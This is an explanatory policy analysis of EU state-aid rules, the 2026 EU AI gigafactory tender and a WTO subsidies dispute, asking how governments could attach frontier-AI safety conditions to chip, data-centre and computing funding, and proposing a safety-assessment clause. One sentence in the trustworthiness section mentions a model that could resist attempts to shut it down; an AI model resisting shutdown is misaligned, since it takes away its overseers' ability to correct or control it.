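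On 20 August 2024 the European Commission allowed Germany to give €5 billion to the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) for a chip plant in Dresden. fDi Intelligence's *The FDI angle* put the total investment at more than €10 billion and reported that TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, planned to own 70 percent of ESMC, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP owning 10 percent each. The plant will make chips for cars and industrial machines and should reach full output of 480,000 silicon wafers a year by 2029, according to the Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024). Its chips will be several generations older than those used to train frontier AI, but a large national grant for an AI data centre would face the same treaty rules.

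### What counts as state aid

Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans state aid unless an exception applies. Support is state aid only if it meets four tests. *State Aid SA.103083 (2022/N)* (2022), the European Commission decision that let Italy fund a plant in Catania, Sicily, is the clearest published example of how the Commission applies these tests to chip plants. STMicroelectronics (ST) wanted to make wafers there from silicon carbide, a material for power electronics in electric cars. The Commission approved aid for the Dresden plant on the same principles.

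To count as state aid, support must come from state resources and be the state's own decision. The economy ministry awards the Dresden grant from the federal budget, according to *Genehmigung staatlicher Beihilfen nach den Artikeln 107 und 108 des Vertrags* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Italy paid for Catania out of an EU recovery fund, but the money still counted as state resources because the Italian government controlled it.

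The support must also give the recipient an advantage it would not get on the market, and it must be selective, meaning it favours certain companies or products. A grant to a single named company meets both conditions. Finally, the support must threaten to distort competition and must affect trade between member states. This condition is easy to meet. In the Catania case, it was enough that companies trade chips across the EU and that the grant would strengthen ST against its competitors.

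If a European government copied the American write-offs and let every company deduct the full cost of its equipment at once, the measure would probably not be state aid, because it would not be selective, and the Commission could not block it under state-aid rules. A tax break for AI data centres alone would probably be selective.

### Notification and the ban on early payment

Article 108(3) requires a government to notify the Commission of planned aid and wait for its decision before paying. The Commission then has two months for a preliminary review. If it has serious doubts, it must open a formal investigation, in which competitors and other member states can comment.

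Governments and the Commission do much of the work before the formal notification. Italy began talks with the Commission about Catania in May 2022, notified the aid on 16 September and received approval on 4 October. The Commission approved both the Italian and the German aid without a formal investigation. A government that wanted safety conditions in such a deal would do best to agree them with the company during the early talks, because the Commission assesses the deal that the government submits.

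The ban applies to paying the aid, so a company may start building at its own risk. ST applied for aid in April 2021 and started work in January 2022, nine months before the approval. The Commission still accepted that the aid had changed ST's behaviour, because ST had applied before starting work.

### Weighing benefits against harm

Under Article 107(3)(c), the Commission may allow aid that helps to develop an economic activity if the aid does not harm trading conditions to an extent contrary to the common interest. Aid that meets these conditions is called compatible aid. The Commission has no detailed guidelines for chip plants, so it applies the treaty directly, using principles it published in February 2022.

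The European Commission found that Europe had no mass-production plant comparable to ESMC's in Dresden and that ESMC would not have invested without public support. A TSMC spokesperson had told fDi Intelligence the same. Any company that wants a grant has reason to say this, so the Commission's check of the company's alternatives is more persuasive than the spokesperson's statement.

The Commission counted a more secure supply of chips and access to the plant for smaller companies and universities as benefits. In the Catania case, it also counted up to 700 jobs at the plant, in a region with high unemployment, and the usefulness of better power chips for electric vehicles. In a German case about steel made with hydrogen, it counted the example the plant would set for the rest of the industry, according to Lexxion, a publisher on state-aid law. A developer's promise to publish its safety tests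 so that competitors could use them too might count in the same way. This is an inference from these cases, since no decision seems to have addressed such a promise.

### How large the aid may be

Aid must not exceed the minimum that gets the investment made. For chip plants this minimum is the funding gap, the difference between what the project is worth to the company without aid and what its best alternative is worth:

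largest permissible aid = value of the best alternative − value of the project without aid

Both values are net present values, meaning all future income minus all costs, with money that arrives later counted as worth less. The discount rate sets how much less, and it is normally the return that the company's investors and lenders expect.

The Dresden figures are confidential, but a hypothetical plant can illustrate the calculation. Suppose it costs €10 billion today, brings in €1 billion a year for ten years after running costs, and can then be sold for €2 billion. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the ten years of income are worth €6.1 billion today and the sale is worth €0.8 billion, so the project loses €3.1 billion. The amount of aid the company may get then depends on what it would do without the aid.

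| The company's best alternative | Value of the alternative | Largest permissible aid |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | €0 | €3.1 billion |
| Build in Asia without a subsidy | €1 billion | €4.1 billion |
| Build in Asia with a €2 billion subsidy | €3 billion | €6.1 billion |

In the last row, a foreign subsidy raises the European limit by the same amount. The principles for chip plants allow the comparison with production outside Europe. EU control therefore restrains member states from outbidding one another, since each offer needs approval, but it does much less to stop Europe from matching subsidies in the United States or Asia. Most of the world's frontier AI companies are in countries outside the EU system.

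The amount a plant needs also depends on the discount rate. The invented plant would need €2.7 billion at 9 percent and €3.4 billion at 11 percent. The Commission accepted 9.9 percent for ST's Catania plant, while the hydrogen-steel project used 5.78 percent. The Commission reran the Catania calculation with a rate one point higher and lower, and with prices that rose or fell faster, and concluded that small changes did not overturn the result.

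In Catania, the alternative to making wafers was to keep buying them, mostly from the American company Wolfspeed. Italy compared the two options over ten years and found a gap of €292.5 million, about 40 percent of the €730 million construction cost. The Commission checked the construction cost against outside engineers' estimates and suppliers' quotations.

Italy then promised to pay no more than €292.5 million in total over several years, although the funding gap was already stated as a present value. Six equal yearly instalments would have been worth only about €234 million to ST at the 9.9 percent discount rate. The European Commission treated the cap as an extra safeguard. The cap also suggests that ST needed less aid than the official minimum, or that it valued a secure supply of wafers more than the calculation allowed.

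Aid equal to the funding gap leaves the company only as well off as it would be with its best alternative, so if the calculation is right, no money is left to pay for extra safety conditions. A government would need to include the cost of safety work in the project's costs from the start. In the invented example, audits and testing at €50 million a year would add about €0.3 billion to the largest permissible aid, if the Commission accepted them as a genuine cost of the project.

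### What the Dresden plant must do

The Commission published ESMC's main obligations but did not say who would inspect each one. The right-hand column below follows from the EU's 2023 Chips Act, German budget law and the arrangements in Catania.

| Obligation | Who checks |
|---|---|
| Spend the grant on the plant | The German economy ministry |
| Accept orders from any customer, not only its owners | The Commission, through the plant's status under the Chips Act |
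| Give small companies and universities special access and support | The ministry and the Commission |
| Put priority orders first during a chip shortage | The Commission, which issues the orders |
| Keep investing in next-generation chips and in training | The Commission, through the same status |
| Share unexpectedly high profits with Germany | An independent auditor and the ministry |

An Open EU Foundry is a first-of-a-kind plant that reserves at least part of its capacity for outside customers. ESMC has received this status, according to Design & Reuse, a semiconductor industry website. None of the published obligations concerns the safety of a technology, which is unsurprising for a plant that makes chips for cars.

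Section 44 of the German federal budget code, one of the grant's two legal bases, requires the ministry to decide how a recipient must prove that it spent the money properly and to reserve a right to inspect. In Catania, Italy would pay against final invoices rather than estimates and hold back the last instalment until officials had audited the project. The government must keep its records for ten years and produce them within 20 working days if the Commission asks.

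These checks mostly concern money. The European Court of Auditors (2025), which examines EU spending, found that the Commission did not know how far state aid for chip plants contributed to EU objectives. If it is hard to tell whether a subsidised plant is helping with something as countable as chip production, it would be much harder to check a promise to make AI models safer. Economy ministries and accountants do not normally have the skills to test a model.

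### Repayment when a project does better than forecast

ESMC agreed to share with Germany any profits above current expectations. The Commission has not announced the rate, but the Catania decision has a full formula, which Italy copied from the rules for Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEIs).

IPCEIs are joint projects, normally of at least four member states, that the Commission can approve under a separate provision, Article 107(3)(b). In June 2023 it ruled on notifications from Austria, Italy and other states in a single decision, *State Aid SA.101202 (2023/N)* (2023). The microelectronics IPCEI approved in 2018 funded research and the first industrial use of a technology, but not mass production. It helped ST develop a pilot line for silicon-carbide wafers, and the 2022 grant paid for the factory that followed.

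The repayment rule works the same way under both provisions. In Catania, ST keeps separate accounts for the plant, and an independent auditor approves the actual figures every year. Starting in June 2025 and then every three years until 2033, Italy compares the plant's actual cash flows, excluding the aid, with the aid it has paid, after allowing for what ST would have earned by buying wafers. If the comparison shows a surplus, ST pays the state either 60 percent of it or a percentage equal to the aid divided by the eligible costs, whichever is lower. With €292.5 million of aid and €730 million of eligible costs, ST would repay about 40 percent of any surplus.

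ST keeps the rest so that it has a reason to run the plant well. This clawback corrects for a forecast that was too pessimistic, so a company that does what it promised may still have to pay. It would not penalize a developer for skipping a safety test.

Applying it to frontier AI would also raise a problem that came up in Catania. ST uses all the wafers itself, so the plant has no sales and the formula values the wafers at market prices instead. An AI developer that trained its own models in a subsidised data centre would be in the same position. If the formula valued the computing time at the market rental price, the state would get a share of any rise in that price but no share of the profits from a model, however large.

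### Recovery and other sanctions

After a formal investigation, the Commission can issue a conditional decision, which allows aid only if the state and the company meet stated requirements. The Commission approved the Dresden aid without a formal investigation, so it could not impose such conditions. The obligations come from commitments that Germany and ESMC made, which the Commission relied on in its approval. If ESMC ignored them, the Commission could treat the money as misused aid and open an investigation. The EU's 2015 procedural regulation also lets the Commission inspect a recipient's premises if it seriously doubts that the parties are complying with an approval.

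The main sanction is a recovery order, which the Commission normally issues when it finds that a state has paid incompatible aid without approval or that a recipient has misused its aid. The state must then take the money back with compound interest from the day of payment. A company that had held €100 million for three years would owe about €112.5 million at a 4 percent rate. The Commission's power to order recovery lapses after ten years. A government that refuses to collect can be taken to the EU's Court of Justice, and the Commission can make a company wait for new aid until it has repaid the old.

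Recovery aims to restore competition by removing the recipient's advantage, so it carries no fine. If the full €5 billion Dresden grant were subject to recovery and the chance of detection were one in five, the expected loss from breaking the conditions would be €1 billion. That would be enough to enforce conditions that cost the recipient up to €1 billion to meet. The expected loss would be far lower for most grants.

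Germany could enforce a safety condition without waiting for the Commission. Under its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority can revoke a grant and reclaim the money with interest if the recipient fails to meet an obligation attached to the grant. This is probably quicker, but it leaves the decision to a government that has just spent billions attracting the company and so has more reason than the Commission to be lenient.

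### Who may go to court

A member state can challenge any approval before the EU courts within two months, without showing that the aid harms it. A competitor contesting the Commission's weighing of benefits and harm must normally prove that the aid substantially affects its own market position. A competitor can more easily argue that the Commission should have opened a formal investigation, because it is then only defending its right to comment.

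Scandlines, a ferry company, has used these rights to challenge Danish aid for a tunnel under the Fehmarn Belt, which will compete with its ships. In December 2018, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's first approval. The Commission approved the aid again, and the court ruled on Scandlines' new challenge only in February 2024, according to Lexxion's *Applying the Funding Gap Method to an Important Project of Common European Interest*. With a similar delay in a case about an AI data centre, the chips could be obsolete before the judgment.

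Campaigners have an even harder time contesting aid in court. Greenpeace Energy, a German supplier of green electricity, tried to challenge British aid for the Hinkley Point nuclear plant, but the courts refused to hear the case because the aid did not affect it differently from many other suppliers. An organisation that campaigns for AI safety and sells nothing would probably fare no better. In 2025 the Commission created a way for environmental organisations to request reviews of some aid decisions that may breach environmental law, but the procedure does not cover the EU's AI Act.

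If a government pays aid before the Commission has approved it, a competitor can also ask a national court to stop the payment or order its return.

### Aid rules for AI and data centres in 2025 and 2026

The biggest change to the aid rules in 2025 was the European Commission's *Framework for State Aid measures to support the Clean Industrial Deal* (2025). It sets out when the Commission will allow aid for investments such as renewable energy, cleaner factories and the manufacture of clean technology. It has no category for AI data centres, although cheaper clean power could help them indirectly.

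The Commission has continued to approve aid for chip plants one at a time. By its fourteenth decision, in 2026, it had allowed about €14.2 billion, over a third of it for the Dresden plant (European Commission, 2026). Four more approvals in Germany followed, totalling €659 million (European Commission, *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities*). The Commission links these approvals to the planned Chips Act 2.0, which is meant to build capacity for the most advanced chips as well as ordinary ones. Support under the act could eventually extend to the chips that run AI.

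No rule change in 2025 or 2026 appears to create a separate category of aid for frontier AI. A government that wants to fund a large data centre, including its share of an EU gigafactory, would therefore use the general routes, such as an IPCEI, aid for poorer regions or a case-by-case assessment under Article 107(3)(c).

The General Block Exemption Regulation lets governments pay many standard kinds of aid, including research grants up to set amounts, without the Commission's prior approval. The current version expires at the end of 2026, and the Commission has been working on its replacement. The exemption does not cover aid with conditions that break EU law. Requiring a developer to hire a safety auditor from the funding country would probably disqualify a grant, while accepting qualified auditors from anywhere in the EU should not.

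### The Hinkley Point judgment

The best argument for bringing safety law into state-aid decisions comes from a dispute over Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power plant in south-west England. In 2014 the Commission approved British support for the plant, including a guaranteed electricity price for 35 years and a state guarantee for the builders' debt. Austria, which opposes nuclear power, asked the EU courts to annul the approval. It lost in the General Court in 2018 and appealed.

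In *Austria v Commission* (C-594/18 P), decided on 22 September 2020, the Court of Justice rejected the appeal but held that EU environmental principles applied to the case. The General Court had held that they did not, because a separate treaty governs nuclear energy. The Court of Justice also held that the Commission cannot approve aid for an activity that breaks EU environmental law. If the Commission finds such a breach, it must refuse the aid without weighing benefits and harm.

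Austria lost because it had not shown a breach. It relied on broad principles, including protection of the environment and the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when risks are uncertain. The Court held that these principles do not rule out aid for nuclear power in all circumstances. It also held that when the Commission weighs the aid, it looks at harm to competition and trade and need not consider how far a lawful project undermines environmental principles.

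The Commission can count a project's wider benefits in its favour, but it can count wider dangers against the project only if they amount to a breach of law. It could therefore credit an AI developer for sharing safety research, but it would have no obvious ground for refusing aid over a model that was dangerous but legal.

### Could the Commission refuse aid over the AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Neither the courts nor the Commission appear to have considered whether a breach of these duties would block state aid. The argument that it would is an inference from the Hinkley Point case.

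The case for it is strong in principle. The Court reasoned that the Commission cannot approve aid that breaches EU law, although the dispute before it concerned environmental law. The Commission's practice is equally general. In the Catania decision, it checked whether the aid, its conditions or the supported activity could violate a relevant provision of EU law. In September 2025 the Court went further and annulled the approval of Hungarian aid for the Paks II nuclear plant, because the Commission had not properly checked whether giving the construction contract directly to a Russian company complied with public purchasing rules, which are unrelated to the environment.

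The difficulty is linking the aid to the breach. At Paks, the contract was part of the project that the aid paid for. A data centre does not itself break AI law, and its owner might train thousands of models in it or rent it to other companies. Unless the aid paid for a particular model, the Commission could reasonably treat a developer's conduct as a separate matter for the officials who enforce the AI Act, who have their own fines and procedures.

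Timing is also an obstacle, because the Commission decides before the money is paid, often years before anyone trains a model with it. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and it is debatable how far that exclusion covers frontier training. In Catania, the Commission checked for breaches largely by noting that it had received no complaints and had not formally accused Italy of an infringement connected with the case. A similar check on an AI developer would catch only a violation that someone had already reported, and duties as general as reducing serious risks leave a lot of room to argue that no violation occurred.

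Hinkley Point could therefore stop aid in the rare case where a developer has an established and continuing breach closely tied to the funded project. A government that wanted more could write safety work into the deal, as Germany did with access for small companies in Dresden. For instance, the developer could promise to have independent testers examine every model trained with the subsidised computing, and Germany would include that promise in its notification to the Commission. If the developer broke the promise, the ministry could revoke the grant under national law without proof of a breach of the AI Act. The Commission might also treat the aid as misused, though its case would be weaker if the promise had played no part in its approval.

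## The EU's AI gigafactory tender of 2026

The EU has chosen to support its planned AI gigafactories through off-take, promising to buy computing time from a facility before it is built, rather than paying part of the construction cost as the Dresden grant does.

The legal basis for the tender is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which defines a gigafactory as a facility able to handle very large AI models from development to large-scale use. It lets the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, choose the projects. EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026. Its *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets many conditions on who controls a gigafactory and who may use it, but very few on the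 safety of the models that companies train there.

### What the EU buys

The winning bidders, probably groups of companies and investors, pay the whole cost of building and running their gigafactories. EuroHPC and the host country buy a guaranteed share of the computing time, mainly for researchers, public administrations and small companies. Other participating countries may buy some too. In the first contracts, at least half of this publicly bought time comes with managed tools for training and adapting models. The rest comes as ready-to-use services, such as hosted models that a town hall could use without hiring AI specialists.

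A consortium receives no public money until it has installed its first chips and passed a technical audit, which it must do within 18 months of signing. Payments then run for five years. A consortium that signed in spring 2027 could receive its first payment as late as autumn 2028 and its last in 2033.

In answers to questions before the call, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking had described the option of contributing upfront to equipment costs. The final tender provides only for buying computing time, which makes it easier to enforce conditions because the funder can withhold later payments.

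EuroHPC expects the discounts that large, long-term buyers normally get. If bidders offer these discounts, the purchase may include little or no subsidy in the sense used here, though a guaranteed public buyer could still make it easier for bidders to borrow.

### The two lots and the money

The tender has two lots, one for medium-sized gigafactories and one for large ones. Both have two phases.

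| | Medium lot | Large lot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The minimum of 100,000 chips applies only to the large lot, not to all seven gigafactories as news reports said. EuroHPC counts chips in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip counts as 7.27 H100s, so about 13,800 Rubin chips would meet the minimum.

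The EU will provide €1 billion across all seven projects in the first phase and could add €4 billion in the second. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, which gives the €10 billion of public money in the Commission's announcement. Only the first-phase funding is firm, because the €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the EU has yet to adopt.

The EU may contribute at most 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment. That cost includes chips, storage, networking, racks and their cooling, and essential software, but not the building, general utilities or running costs. A large project therefore needs about €1.2 billion of computing equipment to receive the full €200 million in the first phase, and about €5.9 billion over both phases to receive the full €1 billion.

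EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. If a large project's computing equipment cost €4 billion, the cap would limit the EU's contribution to €680 million, about a third less than the advertised maximum.

### When state-aid rules apply

EuroHPC designed the competition around the rule that support is state aid only if it is the state's own decision. Host countries commit their money before the bidding opens and have no role in evaluating the bids. In its earlier answers, EuroHPC warned that a country that funded only gigafactories with all their sites in one country would gain some control over the choice of consortium, which would weaken the argument that the support was not the state's decision.

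State-aid rules do apply to anything a host country pays beyond the EU's contribution. If the EU put €200 million into a project and the host country paid €300 million to secure extra computing time, the additional €100 million would have to comply, as would any land, buildings, equipment or staff that public bodies provided. The host country would need the approval routes in the previous section only for this extra support. No court has tested this reasoning, because there are no contracts yet to challenge.

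The arrangement makes it harder for one country to set stricter safety conditions. A government that attached its own conditions to its share would influence which consortia could win, and might turn the joint purchase into state aid. This inference from EuroHPC's answers suggests that a safety condition should come from EuroHPC and apply to every bidder.

The tender also deals with subsidies from outside the EU, which EU state-aid rules do not cover. Bidders must report financial contributions of €4 million or more from any non-EU country over the previous three years. Under the EU's 2022 Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the Commission can prohibit the award of a contract to a bidder whose foreign subsidies distort the EU market. A company could lose the contract if it used American or Gulf subsidies to underbid its rivals.

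### Which conditions decide eligibility

EuroHPC marks each main requirement as either a test of eligibility or part of the scoring.

| Condition | How EuroHPC uses it |
|---|---|
| EU companies or citizens control the company that coordinates the project | Eligibility |
| The operator and all sites are in an EU member state | Eligibility |
| The facility reaches the minimum number of chips | Eligibility |
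| Operational data stay in the EU, under a member state's law | Points |
| The facility complies with the AI Act and data-protection law | Points |
| Qualified staff in the EU run the core systems | Points |
| The operator screens all users | Points |
| A public body approves sensitive foreign users | Points |
| The operator adds security for dual-use work | Points |

American, British, Japanese and Emirati companies may join a consortium, though they cannot coordinate it. Chinese companies are not eligible.

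The public body in the table is the Public Governance Body, on which the Commission and the funding countries sit. An operator needs its approval to give access to a non-EU customer that might raise concerns about the EU's security, strategic interests or independence. The body also monitors the types of users the facility serves and must authorise major changes in ownership, financing or purpose.

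Operators must add physical protection and follow NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, for dual-use work (work with both civilian and military applications) and other sensitive tasks, such as simulating an attack on a power grid. They do not have to handle classified information.

Bidders cannot ignore the conditions that only earn points, because EuroHPC describes them as minimum requirements for the whole contract and rejects bids that do not comply with the applicable ones. Evaluators also exclude any bid that falls below the pass mark in a scored category. But a bidder with a thin plan for screening users or complying with the AI Act could still pass and win on price.

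### How much weight trustworthy AI gets

Half of a bid's final score comes from a quality assessment, a quarter from scale and services, and a quarter from price. The quality assessment combines technical quality (40 percent), potential impact (20 percent) and financial feasibility (40 percent).

| Part of the bid | Maximum share of the final score |
|---|---|
| Price of the computing time | 25 |
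| Technical quality | 20 |
| Financial feasibility | 20 |
| Number of chips | 12.5 |
| Range and quality of services | 12.5 |
| Benefit to Europe's AI industry and independence | 10 |

Trustworthiness, user support and cybersecurity share one heading, worth up to 15 of the 100 technical points. After weighting (15 × 0.4 × 0.5), that is 3 of the 100 points in the final score. For trustworthiness, EuroHPC requests evidence of a security management system, encryption, protected areas for sensitive work and a plan for withstanding future quantum computers. These measures protect the facility and its users' data, but they would not show whether a model trained there could help someone make a weapon or could resist attempts to shut it down.

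A bidder can earn up to 6.25 points for ready-to-use AI services. These include hosted models, guardrails (filters on what a model accepts or produces) and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. The guardrails and compliance tools help customers who want to be careful, but no customer has to use them.

Size counts for much more than trustworthiness in the scoring. A bidder for the large lot gains 5 points by planning an eventual 200,000 chips instead of 100,000, which is more than the maximum score for the whole heading that includes trustworthiness. Energy efficiency and other sustainability measures earn at most 2 points, but evaluators score them on a numerical scale. A facility gets the top efficiency rating if its total electricity use is at most 1.10 times that of its computing equipment. Trustworthiness has no such scale, so evaluators could easily give similar scores to very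 different plans.

The tender requires bidders to have an average yearly turnover above €200 million and to have built and run a data centre of at least 5 megawatts. It does not require them to have tested an AI model for dangerous abilities or worked with anyone who has.

### Audit, suspension and termination

The detailed terms are in a model framework contract, which bidders accept by submitting a bid. The tender and EuroHPC's earlier answers outline some of the contract's enforcement terms.

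EuroHPC requires one technical audit before the first payments and another when the facility expands. If a company from an ineligible country takes control of a contractor, EuroHPC may have to terminate the contract. A consortium that fails to complete the agreed phases is likely to face penalties or termination. Bidders who make false statements risk fines and exclusion from EU contracts.

These powers concern ownership, delivery and honesty, and the technical audits check that the promised chips are ready for use. EuroHPC could suspend payments over how a customer trained a model only if the framework contract had a separate term allowing it.

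EuroHPC awards second-phase contracts only to consortia that have met the objectives and obligations in their existing contracts. If those obligations included a safety duty, EuroHPC could refuse to expand a project whose operator had neglected that duty.

### The developer may be only a customer

The conditions bind the consortium, especially the company that operates the gigafactory. The developer of a frontier model might not belong to the consortium or buy from it directly. For example, it could rent chips from a cloud company that had rented a large block of the facility.

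EuroHPC expects some gigafactories to depend on anchor customers, large buyers whose early commitments make a project viable. These may include the big American cloud companies. Anchor customers are allowed to run their own capacity and services without following the terms on data location and EU control, but screening still applies to every end user of the facility, including those who reach it through an anchor customer.

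The operator should therefore know which developers are using its chips, and the Public Governance Body can block some foreign ones. Neither is explicitly required to ask what a developer is training or how it has tested earlier versions. A developer could pass the screening because it is European and then train a model with no safety plan.

The AI Act would apply to that developer once it put the model on the EU market, but its coverage of the months of training and internal use before then is less clear. A gigafactory contract could cover those months, because the operator knows when a customer reserves thousands of chips.

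The public buyers already have more influence over the computing time they purchase. Because they decide who uses it, they could ask for a safety assessment without changing the operator's duties towards its private customers. At a hypothetical price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, €400 million of public money would buy 200 million hours, or about 11 percent of what 40,000 chips would deliver in five years. A condition on public access alone would not cover the rest.

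Some consortia will include AI companies. The Spanish consortium seeking a large gigafactory includes Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). A duty on the consortium would be easier to enforce against such a member than against an outside customer, but it would still need to cover the member's own models explicitly.

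### A condition that would reach the developer

A clause in the framework contract could require the operator to pass a safety duty on to everyone who trains a large model in the gigafactory. It might read as follows:

1. Before a customer uses more than 10 million H100-equivalent hours to train a model, it must give the operator a safety assessment that an independent auditor has checked.
2. The assessment must report tests of the developer's most capable existing model for dangerous abilities, explain how the developer will protect the new model against theft, and state which results during training would make it stop.
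3. The operator must include this duty in every customer contract and require anchor customers to include it in theirs.
4. If the assessment is missing, the operator must pause the customer's training. EuroHPC may withhold payments from an operator that fails to do so, and will sign no second-phase contract until an auditor has checked the usage records.

A large gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents would deliver 10 million H100-hours in just over four days. At typical efficiency, that is roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations, the amount of training compute above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Hours are a practical measure because an operator can count them without seeing the customer's code or data.

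A developer might avoid the limit by splitting a training run among several companies or data centres. The contract should therefore apply the limit to the combined hours of related companies and to the combined work on successive versions of the same model. It could also require developers to declare training done elsewhere, but the operator would have trouble checking this.

The clause requires an assessment rather than proof that a model is safe, which nobody can yet provide for a frontier system. This makes a missing document easy to detect and a careful company less likely to be punished over a disputed judgement. But a developer could submit a weak assessment. The quality of the assessment would depend heavily on the auditor, so EuroHPC should approve a list of auditors instead of letting developers choose anyone.

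EuroHPC may have a legal basis for such a clause. It uses the EU's power to protect security and public order in procurement to require approval of sensitive foreign users. The same power could justify checking whether a model might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although EuroHPC has not used it that way.

The timing of the clause would matter more than its wording. If EuroHPC added it after choosing the winners, losing bidders could argue that it had substantially changed the contract they competed for. EuroHPC would do better to add it before bidding closes, even if that meant extending the deadline, or to announce now that second-phase contracts will contain it.

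### What one large project would have at stake

A large gigafactory could receive €400 million of public money in the first phase, half from the EU and half from participating countries. The second phase could bring another €1.6 billion, for a total of €2 billion. These figures assume that the consortium spends enough on equipment to avoid a reduction under the 17 percent cap.

An operator that lost its public contract could sell the computing time to somebody else, so it would lose only the difference between the public price and the next best offer. The last two columns show the highest cost of compliance that the threat of losing the contract could enforce if other customers would pay 30 percent less. For the threat to work, the chance of detection times the loss must exceed the cost of compliance.

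| Money at stake | Public payments | Operator's loss | Enforceable cost at 20% detection | Enforceable cost at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | €400 million | €120 million | €24 million | €96 million |
| Both phases | €2 billion | €600 million | €120 million | €480 million |

The higher detection rate is plausible for missing assessments, since the operator's records would show every large training run, but the lower rate might be more accurate for misleading ones.

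The threat would also weaken over time. After three years of equal payments, €160 million of the first-phase money would remain unpaid, and the operator's loss would fall to €48 million. Most of the possible loss at the start comes from the second phase, which may never happen. If there is an even chance that the next EU budget funds it, the expected loss at the start is €360 million instead of €600 million.

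The 30 percent discount is an assumption, and the actual discount could be larger or smaller depending on prices. First-phase prices are fixed for the whole contract, so an operator would have more to lose if the rental price of its ageing chips fell. Second-phase prices will largely follow inflation and the market price of renting advanced chips, which would narrow the gap between what the public buyers pay and what others would. If computing were scarce, an operator might earn more without the public contract.

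The clause would cost the operator mainly by driving customers elsewhere. If a large cloud company refused to pass the duty on to its own customers, the operator could lose far more than €96 million in sales. So the clause should demand little beyond what a careful developer already does, for example by letting developers reuse the assessment they prepare under the AI Act. Like a condition on cash grants, it would mainly bind smaller European developers, because the richest developers could choose another data centre.

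### Critics and bidders

Some critics think the EU has promised too little money. When the call opened, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. El Derecho reported that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware. This should make the gigafactories easier to build, but it also supports the complaint about dependence on American suppliers.

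In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the European digital policy think tank Open Future calls the plan a risky bet on sovereignty and describes the public money as guaranteed demand. It also notes that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming" in September 2025. The criticism has some force because the exemption for anchor customers could let a gigafactory meet the ownership rules while American cloud companies ran much of its capacity on their own terms.

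Businesses, by contrast, have complained of too many requirements. Portugal is preparing a bid for a site at Sines, a deep-water port, with up to €200 million of public money. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said that German investors were watching but worried about bureaucracy, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). EuroHPC accepts bids of up to 300 pages and asks for evidence on subjects ranging from flood risk to spare parts.

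The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and moved the deadline to 3 December. At the end of November, El Derecho reported a further extension to 30 December, to give bidders for the large lot more time. The report does not make clear whether the new date also applies to the medium lot.

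The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies were not interested, because they often submit complicated bids just before the deadline. The two deadline extensions are better evidence that consortia were struggling to prepare bids. No submitted bid appears to have become public by early December. The clearest serious contender is the Spanish consortium, which also includes the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS and Telefónica.

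The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to start that year. EuroHPC is in a poor position to demand costly safety work until it has more qualified bidders than places.

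## The WTO dispute over US clean-energy tax credits

EU state-aid rules do not bind the United States or China, where the leading frontier developers are. Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement) restricts subsidies that affect trade in goods. In March 2024 China challenged American clean-energy tax credits under the agreement (dispute DS623), and a WTO panel ruled in China's favour in January 2026. China objected to only one condition attached to the credits, so the case is a good guide to the conditions a government may impose.

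Governments can pay subsidies without prior approval from the WTO. To challenge a subsidy, another member government must complain, and a panel of trade experts then hears the case. Companies and campaign groups cannot bring complaints themselves.

### What the tax credits rewarded

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 extended two kinds of tax credit for renewable electricity. An investment credit refunds part of the cost of building a project, and a production credit pays for each kilowatt-hour a plant generates in its first ten years. China challenged a bonus for projects built with American materials, but not the credits themselves.

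*The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) sets out the requirements for the bonus. All the structural steel and iron had to be American, as did a minimum share of manufactured components such as solar panels and battery cells, starting at 40 percent and rising to 55 percent in 2027. On a $100 million solar farm with a 30 percent investment credit, the bonus raised the credit from $30 million to $40 million. A company that used Chinese steel received only the $30 million.

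Large projects received the 30 percent rate only if they paid the prevailing local wage and employed apprentices. Otherwise the rate was 6 percent. China did not challenge this rule, which resembles a safety condition more closely than the steel rule does because it concerns how a company works rather than where it buys its materials.

China also complained about a credit for electric cars, but Congress ended that credit in September 2025 and China withdrew the claim a few days later.

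### What counts as a subsidy

The WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures covers support that is a financial contribution by a government, gives the recipient a benefit, and is specific to certain companies or industries.

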